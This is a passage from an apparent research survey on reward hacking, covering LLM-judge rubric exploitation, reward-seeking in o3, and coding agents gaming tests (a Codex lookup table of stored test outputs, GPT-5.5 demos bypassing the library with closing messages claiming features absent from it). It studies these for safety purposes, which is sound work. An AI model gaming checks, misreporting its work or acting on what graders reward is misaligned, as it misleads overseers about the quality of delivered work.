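For example, π might write honest routines that work 90% of the time, and π′ might always write the fake. Moving from π to π′ raises the test reward from 0.9 to 1 and lowers the true value from 0.9 to 0. The definition describes the test, not the model's behaviour, so a test can be hackable even if no model ever moves from π to π′.

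Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every imperfect test is hackable in this sense. If the model can adopt any random mixture of behaviours, a test that distinguishes between policies at all is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the overseer would. Small shifts in the mixture can move the two averages in almost any combination of directions, so unless the test and the overseer agree completely, some shift raises one average and lowers the other. Imperfect but unhackable tests exist when the model can choose only from a finite list of policies. But a language model's probabilities can vary continuously, so this exception is of little help.

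The overseer can't tell from the theorem how much harm to expect. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) addresses that question for tests that omit something the overseer values. Suppose a report's value is its completeness times its accuracy, the model has 10 units of effort to divide between them, and the test rewards only completeness.

| Completeness (what the test rewards) | Accuracy | Value to the overseer |
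|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Training on this test helps the overseer at first, because the model was neglecting completeness. Beyond 5 units, the value falls even though the test score keeps rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which optimising any such incomplete objective for long enough makes the value arbitrarily low. The overseer must want more of every attribute, the attributes must compete for limited resources, and the omitted ones must be able to fall far enough that the loss outweighs every gain.

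These conditions also suggest that an incomplete test can be harmless if training stops early or if the model can improve one attribute without sacrificing another. In either case, the overseer may see only gains.

The overseer does better if they can revise the objective along the way. An overseer who checks when completeness has reached 7 can start rewarding accuracy, and the value climbs back toward 25. But rewarding accuracy alone would eventually overshoot too, so they have to keep checking. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an objective that covers the whole state of the world, which can discourage the agent from disturbing things it has no instructions about.

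### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric lets an overseer use the same training method for work that no program can check. A language model acts as judge and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual reward formula:

R = [Σ(w>0) w·g + Σ(w<0) |w|·(1 − g)] / Σ|w|

Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for something the answer should contain and negative for something it should not. The judge sets g to 1 if the criterion's description fits the answer and to 0 if not. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming a warning sign, 3 for recommending a doctor and −2 for inventing a dose. An answer that names the sign but doesn't recommend a doctor gets 5 points for the sign and 2 for not inventing a dose, so it scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10, or 0.7. GRPO then uses that score in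 the same way as a unit test result.

This reward can go wrong if the judge credits a criterion that the answer does not meet, or if the judge applies the rubric correctly but the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the two problems separately.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in other runs, about 19,800 science prompts. In each field they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept everything else the same. A panel of three more capable models from different companies marked the answers against the same rubrics, but its marks did not affect training. Every 25 iterations, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three panel members.

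| | Weak judge, medicine | Weak judge, science | Strong judge, medicine | Strong judge, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel on the untrained model's answers | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Verdicts that wrongly gave credit | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected during training | 39% rising to 65% | 63% rising to 75% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

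So the judge, which was wrong in the answer's favour on only a tenth of criteria at the start, was wrong about most of the new credits by the end. That share could have risen even if the model was not increasingly exploiting the judge, because as real improvements run out, the same number of random mistakes makes up a larger share of new credits. But the model's answers did get worse. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

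The reward did not reveal this decline, since the weak judge's scores were at or near their highest when training finished. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that requires no second judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers would be if the model had not seen the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric's criteria. In every run, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.

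The judges wrongly gave credit 53,447 times, and three kinds of mistake each accounted for about a third of these cases. Sometimes a criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer that had only one. Sometimes the judge credited a claim that the answer only implied, and sometimes it accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, in nearly the same proportions. An overseer can reduce the first kind by splitting compound criteria, but the other two would probably persist even with a well-written rubric.

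### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for gaps in the rubric itself by having the panel compare the trained and untrained models' answers, first with the rubric and then without it. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

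On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, since the reward covered completeness and left out most of the other qualities.

The rubrics' contents may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and under 9% checked that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. Listing what a good medical answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. During training, the share of "contain this" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

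A stronger judge still reduced the loss of quality. In a comparison of all four runs, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. But even in science, judges without a rubric preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the untrained one only 37.6% of the time.

The evidence is limited because Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once and did not test whether adding penalties to the rubrics would have prevented the decline. The panel's verdicts on single rubric criteria matched those of human experts about as well as experts match each other, but this comparison did not check the panel's overall preferences. The trained model was also small and is now old. Still, three judges from three companies agreed on the direction of every change, and they reversed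 their preference when the rubric was removed, which is hard to explain by poor marking.

### Revising the rubric during training

An overseer can respond to these failures without letting the policy write the rubric. In the repairs researchers have tried, either a separate model drafts the criteria on the overseer's behalf or a fixed rule selects them.

Shao and colleagues revise the rubric after every round of answers. Before training, a language model searches the web for each question and uses what it finds to write initial criteria, which stay in the rubric throughout training. During training, the model being trained answers each question several times. GPT-4.1 compares the answers and proposes new criteria, some rewarding a strength the rubric missed and others penalising a common fault. For example, if the model being trained copies passages word for word to make its citations look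 precise, a new criterion can penalise copying. The procedure then discards any criterion on which all the answers score the same and keeps those that separate the answers most.

DR Tulu, the eight-billion-parameter model trained this way, scored between 6.4 and 16.0 points higher on four research benchmarks than it did before reinforcement learning. That gain combines the benefits of reinforcement learning and of revising the rubric, so it cannot show how much the revisions contributed.

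*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares its method with fixed rubrics on a video-script task. The method replaces a criterion only when every answer in the group gets full marks on it. Such a criterion adds the same amount to every reward and cancels out of GRPO's advantage, so removing it takes nothing away from the current update. The method keeps criteria that every answer fails, because they may describe something the model still has to learn.

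Averaged over four training runs, this method scored 3.82 points higher on a 100-point scale than a fixed rubric for each prompt. That gain came from replacing old criteria with penalties for flaws in the current answers. Replacing them with rewards for good qualities gained only 1.98 points, which fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that rubrics give too little weight to what answers should avoid.

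Revision can also do harm. When Tian and colleagues adapted DR Tulu's procedure to script writing, it scored 70.37, below the fixed rubric's 71.98. They suggest that such procedures can discard criteria that are still useful. The result is weak evidence against DR Tulu's original method, because a competing team adapted it and used a smaller model and a different task. But it does show that changing a rubric frequently is not enough, and that the rule for what to keep matters. The new method's gain of 3.82 points is less certain because GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacement criteria and scored the final scripts, but people also favoured the new method in blind comparisons.

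### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the rubric's wording but ignore a random 30% or 50% of its criteria at each training step. They score all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares those answers' scores with each other. If the policy has learned to open every answer with a tidy summary because one criterion rewards good organisation, the summary now raises the score only when that criterion is kept.

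Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward organisation and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout therefore groups similar criteria and drops them together.

When an eight-billion-parameter model was trained on medical prompts with the full rubric, its score from a strong judge on a hard version of HealthBench peaked at 31.2% at about step 240 and then fell. Meanwhile, its score from the weaker judge that supplied the reward rose to 72%. Dropping half the criteria raised the strong judge's average score over the last third of training by 2 points on that benchmark and by 7 on a science benchmark. For other model sizes, the best gains ranged from 1.7 to 5.3 points, although one configuration gained nothing.

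Randomly dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. On the science benchmark, the model trained with the full rubric fell 21.5 points from its peak, and the one trained with half the criteria fell 16.4. Both peaked at about the same score, so an overseer could get most of the benefit by having a strong judge check the model now and then and stopping training near the peak. In these experiments the strong judge cost at least 20 times as much per word as the weak one, which made it too expensive for every answer but affordable for occasional checks.

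### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for gaps in a rubric before the policy can find them. One language model writes an answer designed to earn full marks while failing at the task. The ordinary judge marks it, and a second judge decides whether it has a serious defect. If the attack succeeds, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are still intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

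In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only whether the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks the continent.

The researchers first tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics from this procedure scored the better answer higher in 77.1% of cases, averaged over nine sets, against 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker did not write actual answers, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers but did not try to fool the rubric. In training, rubrics from the full procedure produced the best results in 13 of 15 settings across three models.

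An attack can reveal only defects that the second judge recognises, and the attacker may miss some that a policy would find over thousands of steps. So this procedure can only supplement revision during training.

Another option is to reward answers by comparing them with each other instead of scoring each one separately. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to uncover hidden bad behaviour in other models by questioning them. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, and then for whether it identified a behaviour they had planted. The auditor gamed both rewards, either by manufacturing alarming findings or by announcing conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same target and reward the better one worked more reliably. Rosu and Wang also had to include targets with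 no hidden bad behaviour, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms.

### Learning to please the grader

All these repairs are meant to make the reward match the overseer's wishes more closely. But a model may learn to care about the grading itself, and a good score is then weaker evidence of how it will behave when nobody is grading. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking, meaning that the model forms a picture of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

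*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives examples to show that reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. The boat that circled the lagoon hacked its reward without any concept of reward. A coding model that considers faking a test result, decides that a grader would probably notice, and solves the problem properly is seeking reward without hacking it. Its work is fine, but its good behaviour depends on it expecting to be caught if it cheats.

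When the grader rewards what the overseer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbooks saying that the grader rewards completing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on the reverse. Comparing how the two copies behave shows whether the model follows what the grader rewards or what the leadership prefers. They didn't just describe the grader in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the description or recognise it as a test.

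*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports results for versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it needed that tool to finish its task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
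|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The pattern was similar in a second honesty test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, and on average across 14 coding tests in which the grader and another authority preferred different programming styles. The model's tendency to side with the grader grew over training, but its choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. That makes it less likely that the model was simply becoming more obedient in general.

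The measurement also gave the expected result on a model whose habits the researchers knew. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 33 points for gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version of it that had been taught to hack rewards. A version of another model, Kimi K2.5, that had learned reward hacking less thoroughly shifted much less.

o3 dates from 2025, and the effect varied from one coding test to another. Nor does it seem to follow from every kind of verifiable-reward training. In December 2026, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after such training, and found no effect. The two models differ in so many ways, including their size and training, that the failure to replicate doesn't identify what makes the difference.

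If the effect is real in current models, correcting a faulty test may accomplish less than the overseer hopes. A model that loses reward for breaking promises may learn to keep them, or it may learn that this grader checks promises. Højmark and colleagues point out that both lessons produce the same behaviour while the grader is checking.

### Why training might favour reward-seeking

GRPO can reinforce a habit that the test doesn't check for. Suppose that in the postcode example, four of the eight answers, including both successful ones, came with reasoning about what the checker would test. The average advantage of those four answers is (2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58)/4, or about +0.58, and that of the other four is −0.58. The update therefore makes reasoning about the checker more common, even if that reasoning didn't help keep the zero.

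*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this effect with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the spread of a trait to its correlation with reproductive success. The paper simulates a policy trained with GRPO, where the reward depends only on the quality of an action. Other traits still spread when they tended to accompany good actions, and declined when they tended to accompany poor ones. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, even if it would have correlated well with reward.

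*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. One such pressure may be variety in training, which *Physics of RL* hypothesizes makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, reward-seeking prevails if training is varied enough, even when it starts out very rare. Asking "what will the grader check?" can help on problems of every kind, whereas a trick for postcodes earns reward only on postcode problems.

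If the hypothesis is right, it raises a problem for rubrics that change during training. Replacing or randomly dropping criteria makes any single trick less rewarding, but it may make a general ability to guess what the judge wants more rewarding. The rubric experiments measured answer quality, not how much the models had learned to follow their graders, so they don't show which effect is larger.

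## What fixed test suites miss and what they wrongly reject

Incomplete tests also cause problems outside training. When an agent writes more code than anyone will read, the overseer may have only the test results to judge it by. *SpecBench*, the May 2026 benchmark that scores programs on both visible and held-out tests, measures how misleading those results can be.

### Programs that pass in parts and fail as a whole

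The benchmark has 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests, which the agent runs repeatedly as it works, mostly exercise single features, and the held-out tests combine the same features. The combinations add no new requirements, because the written specification already tells the agent that people will use the features together. The measure is simple:

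gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

In one task the agent builds a database program that understands the query language SQL. SELECT picks out columns, JOIN combines two tables, GROUP BY gathers rows that share a value, and HAVING filters the resulting groups. Agents often wrote separate code for each command. One such program passed all the visible tests but failed on a query that joined employees to departments, grouped them by a department column and kept only some of the groups, because the grouping code couldn't find a column that came from the join. The program passed 35% of the held-out tests, a gap of 65 points from its score on the visible ones. The task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about 9 points, so the size of the gap is very imprecise.

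Every model scored close to perfect on the visible tests, so those tests could not separate good programs from bad ones. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and held-out scores, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines. On tasks above 25,000 lines it was 100 points, which means that a program passed every visible test and no held-out one. Length is still a crude predictor, accounting for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

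The researchers had the agents revise their programs many times, using three procedures to decide which version to build on. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and in several set-ups it widened in the later steps. In an earlier version of the study, agents tried to speed up code for graphics chips. The difference between their success rate on the visible measure and in realistic use grew from 26 points at step 10 to 58 points at step 100.

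### Gaming or lack of skill

A gap can come from honest failure as well as from gaming. Weaker models had larger gaps, and lack of skill explains this at least as well as gaming does. A weak model may get each feature working on its own and still design a large program badly.

One experiment helps to separate the two explanations. The researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set, which should have closed the gap if agents had neglected combinations only because no visible test checked them. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL task, but it rose by 25 points on a task to build a C compiler and barely moved on several others. So some agents could do the work once the visible tests covered it, and others could not do it at all. Even the SQL result doesn't require a motive to cheat, because an honest agent can also use a failing test to find what to fix.

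The clearest deliberate case comes from the compiler task. OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. It then submitted a program that recognised each test and returned the stored answer, which is useful only for passing those tests. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a genuine compiler, but the search procedure favoured the version with the best score on the visible tests.

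| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL database with separate handlers | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
| Genuine C compiler, passed over | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Lookup table, selected | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

The agent wrote the fake, but the overseer's selection rule ranked it above honest work. When the researchers sorted the finished programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare. Isolated features and missed edge cases were far more common, and the researchers describe the SQL failure as not deliberate. The agents ran on models such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have overtaken. If gaps still shrink as models become more capable, current models would leave smaller ones.

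### Tests that reject good work

Each *SpecBench* task comes with a reference program that passes all the tests, which shows that passing is possible but not that every good program will pass. The best evidence on false rejection comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the code and the text of an issue, usually a bug report or feature request, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Tests that the agent never sees then determine whether the patch is accepted. These tests come from the change with which a human developer originally fixed the issue, so they were written to check one particular fix.

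OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems and removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company explains why it stopped reporting scores on it. It audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

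- 35.5% had tests that insist on details of the original fix.
- 18.8% had tests for functions that the issue never mentioned.
- 5.1% had other faults.

One issue was a request for a diagram tool to show the types of a program's variables. The original developer added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails at the import, before the tests check anything. Another issue was a report that a mathematical function missed one solution of an equation. The original developer dealt with three issues at once, and the tests cover all three, so a patch that fixes only the reported problem can fail.

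The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose the 138 because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% rate can't be assumed to hold for the other 362. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) covered the full set by having two language models read each issue with its tests and decide whether the tests would reject some reasonable, correct fix. A problem was flagged only when both answered yes. On problems already classified using other evidence, this method caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 117 of the 500, or 23%. In one of these, a web form crashed when someone entered an enormous year. The test requires the repaired form to return the exact text "0-0-0", which the issue doesn't mention.

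To check the verdicts, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged tests, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new fix, and 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so the researchers also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of those came from five problems, and on four of them the patches the researchers inspected did miss something that the original test had rightly checked. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on how much of the rejected work was good, though the gap between 61% and 29% is too large for loosening alone to explain.

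The issue doesn't tell an agent that a test requires "0-0-0" or `get_annotation`, but the agent may remember such details from training. OpenAI's other reason for abandoning the benchmark was that every leading model it probed could reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions. On one problem whose tests require an unmentioned parameter, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter in its reasoning from the project's later release notes. Vals AI, which tests models independently, lists Claude Opus 5 at between 90% and 100% in every band of difficulty, or about 97% overall. A model with that score must have passed at least 65 of the 82 problems that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible because of their flaws. Good guesses and familiar conventions may explain some of those passes, but memory is a likely explanation for many.

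OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation five months later. The company estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public problems are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious problems, and engineers judged 249 of them broken. SWE-Bench Pro already gives agents extra lists of requirements and function names to make the tests fairer, yet Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35% of its problems. Ganhotra (2026) objects in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI never published its verdicts on individual problems in either audit, so nobody else can rescore the models without the broken problems.

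### Passing patches that maintainers would turn down

The same benchmark also accepts patches that the maintainers of its projects would reject. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI models can do, had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 agent-written patches without telling them who or what had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted 68% of them. METR counts 68% as a full score, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

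Some of these patches were clearly false acceptances because they did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which tests of behaviour cannot detect. Whether these count as false acceptances depends on what the overseer wanted. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after a review, as a human contributor would, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of producing acceptable patches.

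A maintainer's approval isn't a perfect standard either. The reviewers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged agent-written changes and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human changes in the same projects.

Stricter tests catch some of the faulty code. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) generated plausible but wrong patches for the benchmark's problems and wrote new tests to reject them. The new tests also rejected about a fifth of the patches that had passed, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. But strengthening a test can also make it unfair. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that the SWE-ABS team had to correct or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 problems because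 those tests depended on quirks of the original fix.

In other cases nobody can say whether the work is correct. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes a method that runs an agent's patch and the human fix on the same inputs and compares the results. According to Wu and colleagues, it found suspicious differences in 260 of 877 passing patches. The researchers inspected 77 of those by hand and judged 22 wrong, 4 right and 51 uncertain. More tests would not help with the uncertain patches until somebody decided which behaviour was right.

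METR found much less false rejection than OpenAI did. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The sample is small, so the true rate could be as high as 19%, but that is still far below OpenAI's 59.4%. The results probably differ because the two groups looked at different failures. METR drew its patches from models that included the much weaker Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas OpenAI looked only at problems that o3 had repeatedly failed to solve.

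Suppose a test rejects all bad work and wrongly rejects 10% of good work.

| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Work that is good | 50% | 95% |
| Good work that fails | 5% | 9.5% |
| Bad work that fails | 50% | 5% |
| Share of failures that are the test's fault | 9% | 66% |

The test is the same in both columns, but most of the stronger agent's failures are false rejections. An overseer who keeps an old test while agents improve should therefore trust it less each time a good agent fails it.

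### What held-out tests catch and what they cost

Held-out tests are the standard defence against an agent that fits its work to the tests it can see. Without them, the fake compiler would have looked excellent. Asking the agent to ignore the visible tests is a poor substitute. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) found that language models adapted their code to visible tests even when explicitly told not to, and sometimes copied material from the tests into the program.

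But hiding a test does not help with cases its author forgot. A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision passed every test in a respected suite of more than 900 programs. It scored 83.3% on *SpecBench*'s held-out tests, losing marks mainly because it accepted programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The first suite contains only valid programs, so it could not reveal this fault. *SpecBench* revealed it because its designers included invalid programs. Half of the held-out tests came from the suite the compiler had passed, so the score probably overstates the compiler's correctness.

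The software that runs the tests can also be wrong. Wu and colleagues describe an audit in which correcting the program that reads the test logs changed the verdicts on 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified, with no change to the tests. In an older experiment on automatic repair, the PHP interpreter being repaired was part of the software that judged its tests.

Hiding a test can cause false rejections that an open test would not. If the agents had seen the line that imports `get_annotation`, they could have added a function of that name in seconds. An overseer can avoid much of this by stating every requirement and hiding only the cases that check it. In the shop's database import, the manager would tell the agent that postcodes must keep their leading zeros but not which customers the test will look up. *SpecBench* follows this rule, but SWE-bench could not, because the developers who wrote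 its tests and issue descriptions were working together and had no reason to make either complete.

Tests and answers are also hard to keep secret if they are stored where the agent can reach them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The copied patches would pass the hidden tests, so the models did not need to see the tests.

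Even a well-kept test loses value once the overseer uses its results to guide the work. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) measured this with two sets of tests for each problem, one that guided revisions and one that stayed hidden. Of the 229 first drafts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed the guiding tests, 50 (22%) failed the hidden ones. When the model revised drafts that had failed the guiding tests, another 22 passed them, but 14 of those (64%) failed the hidden tests. The failure rate was still high when the model was told only whether it had passed and wasn't shown the tests. Both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the study's other model, GPT-4o, are old, and a stronger model might make better use of the same feedback.

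An agent can get a bad program past a hidden test by submitting repeatedly, even if it learns nothing from each result. Suppose each bad program has a 10% chance of passing, independent of the others. If the agent submits 20 different ones, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. To keep a pass meaningful, the overseer must limit the number of submissions or reserve another set of tests for the end.

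Held-out tests take work to write. *SpecBench* needed 2,783 of them alongside 1,779 visible ones. When a program fails a held-out test, the overseer also has to decide whether to explain the fault. Explaining it helps the agent repair the program but means the test is no longer held out, while keeping the test secret leaves the agent to guess what went wrong.

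## Coding agents with their own tests and with supplied tests

Held-out tests take so much work to write that an overseer may be tempted to let the agent check its own program, or to supply a test suite that the agent can run as often as it likes. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) compared these arrangements on the same job in *Building to the Test*.

### One data table, built 18 times

The agents had to rebuild a data table, a web-page component that lets people sort columns, select rows and widen columns. Microsoft publishes the original for React, a framework for building web pages, and the new version had to work in Angular, a rival framework. The React code served as the specification, so the agents could check it when they were unsure how the table should behave. The instructions called for a library, a set of parts that other programmers can use in their own programs, and ruled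 out "monolithic demos".

The researchers, who work at Microsoft, ran GitHub's Copilot coding agent with two models that newer ones have since overtaken, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model did the job three times under each of three sets of instructions:

- **No suite.** The agent decided for itself how to check its work.
- **Suite with a warning.** The agent could run 222 tests that open the table in a browser and click, type and drag as a user would. The instructions said to treat the tests as an aid and not as the goal.
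- **Suite without the warning.** The agent could run the same tests, and was to finish when they passed and it had covered what the task required.

Agents with the suite saw the name of each test and whether it passed, but could not read its code.

Without the suite, the agents wrote real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 of the 222 tests when the researchers ran them afterwards. The agents had written 1 to 11 files of their own unit tests per run, but these did not test the clicking and dragging that the suite covers. In one run, Claude considered testing in a browser but decided against it, reasoning that the unit tests covered the logic. The library from that run scored highest of the six but still failed 33 tests.

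Eleven of the twelve runs with the suite scored 221 or 222. But tests that click on a table need a page with a table on it, so the agents also had to build a demonstration program. In seven of the twelve runs, that program did work that the library should have done. In the most extreme run, GPT-5.5 delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library at all. Its closing message listed sorting, selection and resizing among the parts it had built. The table on the demonstration page did sort, but there was nothing a programmer could import to sort a different table.

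### Finding out which code did the work

The test score can't show this, because the tests check only the page. Ma and colleagues therefore audited the code for four functions that must keep track of something as the user acts: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around with the keyboard. For each function, they checked whether the library contained code that did the tracking, such as a list of the ticked rows, and whether the demonstration program called that code. They counted a function as bypassing the library if the library had no such code or if the demonstration program used its own copy instead. The audit probably understates the problem, because a script counted almost any mention of the library's code in the demonstration program as a use of it.

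| | Tests passed, out of 222 | Functions that bypassed the library, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, no suite | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude, suite with a warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude, suite without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5, no suite | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5, suite with a warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT-5.5, suite without the warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

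The researchers confirmed the audit with an ablation. They replaced the library's code for a function with a routine that does nothing, then reran the tests for that function. Two of the runs that scored 222 gave different results. Disabling column resizing in Claude's library made 12 of the 29 resizing tests fail. With column resizing disabled in GPT-5.5's library, all 29 tests still passed because the demonstration program had its own resizing code.

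In 12 of the 20 cases of bypassing, the library contained working code that the demonstration program ignored, and disabling that code never changed a score. The other eight had no library code to disable. Unused code is harder for an overseer to spot than missing code, because the files are present and the tests pass.

Unlike the compiler in *SpecBench* that looked up stored answers, these demonstration programs do sort and select. Ma and colleagues don't call the behaviour reward hacking, because the tests were sound and a correct library would have passed them all. But for an overseer who wanted a library, the agent has raised the test result without delivering the work. The evidence about intent is mixed. The plan in one GPT-5.5 run was to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which sounds deliberate. But several closing messages describe libraries that the code doesn't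 contain, as if the agent hadn't noticed they were missing.

The suite also seems to have displaced work that no test checks. Each of the three libraries Claude wrote without the suite came with the file needed to publish it as a package and 10 or 11 files of unit tests. None of Claude's six runs with the suite produced either, not even the four in which the demonstration program used the library for everything.

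### The run that ignored the suite

GPT-5.5 scored 161 in a run where the agent opened the test tool's help page once but never ran a test. It spent about nine minutes building a library, reviewed the code and stopped. The library contained all four functions, and the score falls within the range of the runs with no suite. Ma and colleagues conclude that the trouble starts when an agent runs the suite, and that access alone is harmless.

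One run is weak evidence for that, and this agent also built no demonstration program, so it could only put its code in the library. The six runs with no suite had no demonstration program either, so their perfect audit results are weaker evidence than they seem. Claude's three runs with the warning are more informative because they had both the suite and a demonstration program. The library still did the work in all three, so the set-up did not force agents to bypass it.

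The researchers had to write a demonstration program for each library that came without one so that they could score it. For the six runs with no suite, these programs ranged from 1,240 to 3,392 lines. The researchers had accidentally given one of them keyboard navigation that the library lacked, and removing it cut the score from 170 to 148. They estimate that remaining errors could affect up to eight tests per run, much less than the gap between 189 and 221.

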